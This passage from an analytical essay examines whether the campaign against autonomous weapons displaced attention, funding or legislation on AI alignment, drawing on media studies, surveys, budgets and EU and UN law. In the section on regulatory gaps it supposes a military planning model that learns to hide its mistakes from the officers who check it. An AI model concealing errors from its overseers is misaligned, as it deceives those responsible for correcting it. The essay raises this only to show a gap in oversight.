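The longest record comes from the New York Times. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) paid online workers to label more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI or robots that the newspaper had published since 1986. The labels separated fear of military uses, such as robotic soldiers and killer drones, from fear of losing control. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the years before 2016. This fear also became more common on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015, the period in which Stop Killer Robots was founded.

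The campaign therefore did not stop people from worrying about loss of control, although the worry might have grown faster without it. The counts are also rough, because a single worker's vote was enough to label a paragraph. When Fast and Horvitz checked the paragraphs labeled as military, about one in five did not belong. They also found only 231 mentions of losing control in the thirty years they studied.

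Measuring alignment's share of AI coverage can also mislead. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles on AI one year, 6 of them about loss of control, and 300 the next year, 12 of them on that subject. The share has fallen from 6 to 4 per cent, but the number of those articles has doubled. If an open letter on weapons prompted an editor to hire a reporter on AI, who then wrote some of the 12, the campaign helped draw attention to alignment even though alignment's share of coverage fell.

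*AI in the headlines* (Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević, 2020) gives the best picture of press coverage in the coalition's most visible years. The researchers read 254 news articles on the ethics of AI published up to October 2018, by which time the press had covered two open letters on weapons, *Slaughterbots* and the protest at Google. Prejudice came up 57 times, privacy 55 times and the weaponisation of AI 29 times. Loss of control was not among the ten most common issues, the tenth of which came up 19 times, but the researchers split related worries among several labels.

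One of their findings does support the claim about attention. When the articles discussed life and death, they were most often about military AI. A reader who wondered how AI might kill people would have learned about military uses rather than systems that escape human control. But weapons appeared in only about one article in nine, so they alone can't have crowded out much coverage of other topics.

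Later studies do not separate weapons from alignment. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported harms or risks from AI between 2022 and 2024. About half covered harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 7 per cent covered existential risks, which included loss of control and misalignment. It had no category for weapons, and some of the articles on existential risks described an uncontrolled system starting a war or launching nuclear missiles.

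A language model did most of the sorting, and in a test, a quarter of the items it labelled existential belonged in other categories. The published instructions define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently a copying mistake, though the model seems to have applied the label in its usual sense anyway. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers found that about a fifth of American articles covered safety failures, but this category includes both human extinction and chatbots whose guardrails break easily.

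There is little sign that weapons drew attention away from alignment in the British Parliament either. *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, from the University of Helsinki, describes 1,025 speeches that mentioned AI between 2015 and 2022. Members talked mostly about health care, data protection, Brexit and industry. Defence became prominent in 2021 because of AUKUS, the security pact with Australia and the United States, not because of killer robots. The risks of AI became a separate topic around the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The researcher did not count weapons and loss of control separately.

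If anything kept alignment out of the news in those years, a focus on the business of AI is a more likely cause than the focus on weapons. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of coverage by six British news outlets and found that most articles took their cue from industry. American officials seem to have had similar priorities. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined the reports of 18 state committees on AI and found that they consistently emphasised benefits over risks, which they tended to discuss briefly and vaguely.

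None of this research measures whether attention to weapons displaced attention to alignment. Someone could test this by comparing coverage of loss of control in the weeks before and after a large, sudden event in the weapons campaign, such as the release of *Slaughterbots* in November 2017. A fall would suggest that coverage of weapons displaces coverage of loss of control, and a rise would suggest that journalists who write about one go on to write about the other. The open letter of July 2015 would make a poor test, because some of its signatories were already warning about superintelligence.

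### Can people worry about two things at once?

The only large experiments on distraction test the more familiar accusation, that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three surveys in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep their tone the same.

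The headlines about existential risk made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third surveys. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second survey, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest survey.

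Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They did not ask about weapons or whether anything draws attention away from alignment. Their result suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers, which makes one version of the claim that weapons distracted from alignment less likely. In remarks published by the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

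Organisations, unlike newspaper readers, have to divide limited money and time between issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the experiments, which leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. For example, a small country may have one diplomat in Geneva for both disarmament and technology, who can worry about both autonomous weapons and superintelligence but can't attend simultaneous meetings on them.

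### Money

Weapons campaigners had too little money to have diverted much from alignment. The Stop Killer Robots coalition received about $1.5 million in the last five months of 2025. In February of that year, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and planned to spend about $40 million on them over five months. The coalition's accounts exclude what members such as Human Rights Watch spend on the issue themselves. But even if the members together spent ten times what the coalition received, the total would be less than half of what Open Philanthropy planned to spend.

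The comparison covers only one year, and nobody seems to have published the figures needed to extend it to the whole period since 2013. It also doesn't show where the money would otherwise have gone. A foundation that supports humanitarian disarmament would more likely have funded work on explosive weapons than research on how to train AI systems.

Work on weapons and work on alignment are most likely to have competed for money from funders who support both. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute recommended a grant for Heather Roff's work on human control that came to about 1.4 per cent of Elon Musk's gift for research. That might have paid for another alignment researcher for a year or so. The institute has since become much richer. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) puts one gift to it at over $600 million. The paper dates the gift to 2024, when the press reported it, but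 the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin made it in 2021. A breakdown of the institute's spending on weapons and on advanced AI would be better evidence than any comparison between organisations that never shared a donor.

### Why AI laws leave out armies

AI rules do separate military from civilian uses. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened for signature an AI convention that excludes national defence. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 deals only with non-military AI.

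Governments left defence out of similar laws before the weapons campaign existed. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 provides that matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the organisation. The AI convention repeats that rule almost word for word, and its explanatory report refers to the statute. The drafters would have had to include the clause even without the campaign against killer robots.

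The European Union also had an older precedent for excluding military uses. Its 1995 directive on data protection excluded defence and state security, 17 years before the coalition formed and when there were no separate treaty talks to cite as a reason. Under the EU's founding treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The European Commission left military AI out of its 2020 white paper and again out of its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. In 2022, the member states widened the exclusion to include national security. The talks on autonomous weapons can hardly explain that addition, since they do not deal with intelligence work such as searching phone records.

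One passage in the AI Act's preamble does fit the claim. It justifies the military exclusion partly by calling public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. Governments had by then spent years discussing such a framework at the CCW in Geneva. This made the exclusion easier to defend, because its supporters could tell any member of the European Parliament who wanted the Act to cover weapons to wait for those talks. But the preamble also cites the EU treaties, which would probably have been enough to justify the exclusion on their own.

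The weapons talks could have mattered more at the UN, because no founding document keeps the General Assembly away from defence. By August 2025 the Assembly had already passed resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI more broadly, so diplomats who wanted a purely civilian panel could say that military questions belonged elsewhere. Yet Costa Rica, which had hosted a conference on autonomous weapons two years earlier, led the negotiations on the panel with Spain, so a lack of interest in weapons among the organisers does not explain why the panel's mandate excluded military AI. A more likely reason is that the great powers would not have accepted a panel of scientists with a mandate to examine their armed forces. The United States had used the same restriction in March 2024, when it sponsored the Assembly's first general resolution on AI.

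EU rules still address alignment despite the split. The preamble of the AI Act lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of the most capable models. The EU's code of practice for such models, published in 2025, calls for developers to assess loss of control. A company that sells one model to both banks and armies still has these duties, because the model is not exclusively military.

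### Killer robots and science fiction

The coalition's name may have hurt alignment by leading people to confuse it with the campaign against weapons, an effect that doesn't show up in budgets or laws. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about a race of evil killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He meant machines that turn against people, not weapons. Stop Killer Robots had been using the same words for two years, so anyone who followed both debates loosely could have thought that Ng was dismissing the campaigners.

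People associated AI with science fiction long before the coalition chose its name. Fast and Horvitz found that the association in the New York Times was strongest in the early 1990s, about twenty years earlier. To explain loss of control to their workers, Fast and Horvitz used the examples of Skynet, the rogue system in the Terminator films, and the film *Ex Machina*. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC had themselves at first dismissed autonomous weapons as too much like science fiction. The campaigners inherited this problem, though their choice of name probably didn't help.

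Experts who complain about AI narratives tend to blame storytellers other than the weapons campaigners. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, they mentioned Hollywood and science fiction. One also mentioned Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose "wonderful stories" about advanced AI make its danger easy to talk about, whether or not it is the greatest danger. People who worry about superintelligence have told many vivid stories themselves, so if such stories make a danger sound unreal, theirs could have that effect too.

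Nobody appears to have tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changes how people respond to warnings about loss of control. It would not be difficult to adapt Hoes and Gilardi's design to do so. One group would read an article about "killer robots" with a picture of an android, and another would read the same article about "autonomous weapons" with a picture of a drone. Both would then read a warning about loss of control and say how seriously they took it. The existing experiments give only a hint. In 2024, after eleven years of headlines about killer robots, people still became more worried when they read that AI might threaten human existence. The phrase had not stopped such warnings from having an effect, but it might have reduced that effect.

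### Who worked on both

People who took part in both debates are easy to find, and the most senior is UN Secretary-General António Guterres. In a 2019 message quoted in *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (2024), a study of UN documents, he called machines that take lives without human involvement "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant". He later urged world leaders to address the "existential threat" of "runaway development of AI without guardrails", according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, he called for a treaty on autonomous weapons and supported a new UN body for AI in general. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the same meeting.

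Guterres spoke about autonomous weapons before he spoke about the wider risks of AI. That sequence fits the claim that the weapons debate led to the wider one, but it is weak evidence on its own. ChatGPT came out in between, and hundreds of AI scientists and executives warned publicly about extinction in May 2023. A Secretary-General who had never heard of killer robots would probably have responded to that warning. The campaign may have made Guterres respond sooner, since he already had a position on which decisions machines must not make.

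Some campaigners also moved into existential risk research. In 2023 a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told a UK parliamentary committee that she had worked for the Women's International League for seven years and coordinated technology developers for the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Her career fits the claim, but the centre had been interested in autonomous weapons since at least 2015, so she may have moved there to continue the same work.

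The weapons campaign also gave people worried about advanced AI access to governments, and this effect is better documented. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, helped set up both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute because he feared advanced AI. In April 2024 he gave a keynote speech at Austria's worldwide conference on autonomous weapons, which would not have taken place without the campaign. Few people who shared his fear had addressed so many governments at once, although he had to talk about weapons.

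Most legislators who have taken up superintelligence seem to have come to it by routes other than disarmament campaigns. The House of Lords debated it in January 2026, and Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened by calling it "the most pressing issue facing humanity". According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), he thanked ControlAI, an organisation that campaigns against superintelligence, for help with his speech. He cited the head of the security service MI5, Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs, but credited no disarmament group in his opening speech.

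In Sweden, too, the early warnings came from outside the weapons campaigns. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of newspaper opinion articles published after ChatGPT appeared, found that academics, mostly mathematicians, economists and philosophers, wrote about long-term risk, while politicians and writers from non-governmental organisations never did. If weapons campaigners had made it easier to warn about advanced AI, one might expect at least one organisation like theirs to be among the first to do so.

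Politicians who consider military AI and existential risk together may reach different conclusions from the campaigners. Members of a US congressional subcommittee discussed both in April 2026, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office. Representative John McGuire of Virginia worried that a model might decide on moral grounds to stop American forces from taking lethal action. Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, fears machines that kill without a human decision.

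### A gap that neither half covers

Those who think the weapons focus narrowed the debate can point to military systems that neither AI rules nor weapons talks cover. This is a better argument than the one about headlines and grants. Suppose a government trains a model only for its armed forces, to plan supplies and defend computer networks, and the model learns to hide its mistakes from the officers who check it. The AI Act does not apply, because the model is exclusively military. The Council of Europe's convention leaves out defence, and the UN's scientific panel is not allowed to study military AI. The talks in Geneva do not cover the model because it is not a weapon.

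This is a serious omission, because a model that has escaped control would be especially dangerous inside an army. The House of Lords Library reports that some experts think loss of control could threaten human existence if the AI had power over systems such as weapons or finance. For most of the time since 2014, governments discussed dangerous military AI mainly at the CCW, whose mandate was limited to weapons. Campaigners chose that forum and worked within its limits. The kind of human control diplomats discussed there would not help a commander whose information came from a deceptive system.

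But the campaigners were only partly responsible for the gap. Governments had their own reasons for excluding armies from the civilian laws, and the CCW could not have taken up supply planning even if asked. The coalition has since tried to narrow the gap with its idea of a pipeline of harm, which connects civilian data to military targeting. The UN's meeting on military AI in June 2026 was also broad enough to include systems that are not weapons. Before 2020, though, campaigners could have said more about military systems that misbehave before anyone connects them to a weapon. In 2010, ICRAC's Berlin workshop had mentioned people losing control of war to machines, but the coalition did little with the idea.

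### What alignment would have gained without the campaign

The argument that the weapons campaign helped, or at least did no harm, depends on what would have happened without it. In 2013 alignment was a small research field with no treaty to propose and hardly any contact with diplomats. If Human Rights Watch had decided never to work on killer robots, its staff would have kept working on explosive weapons or landmines. The governments that met in Geneva would have discussed some other weapon or ended their meetings early.

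AI researchers could contribute the most to both causes, and they don't seem to have neglected alignment. Stuart Russell presented the letter on autonomous weapons in July 2015 and founded a centre for alignment research at Berkeley the following year. He must have spent some weeks on *Slaughterbots* and trips to Geneva that he could have spent on research. But he and the Future of Life Institute also learned from this work how to draft an open letter, hold journalists' attention and speak to diplomats. They used at least the first two skills when they turned to advanced AI.

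Competition between the two causes may become more of a problem because they have begun to need the same diplomats. The CCW's expert group will work on its instrument in 2027 and 2028, while other campaigners ask governments to agree on red lines for advanced AI. Costa Rica has already led work on weapons and on AI in general. If a foreign ministry of that size has to drop one set of talks to staff the other, that would be direct evidence of displacement, which is hard to find in the record up to 2026.
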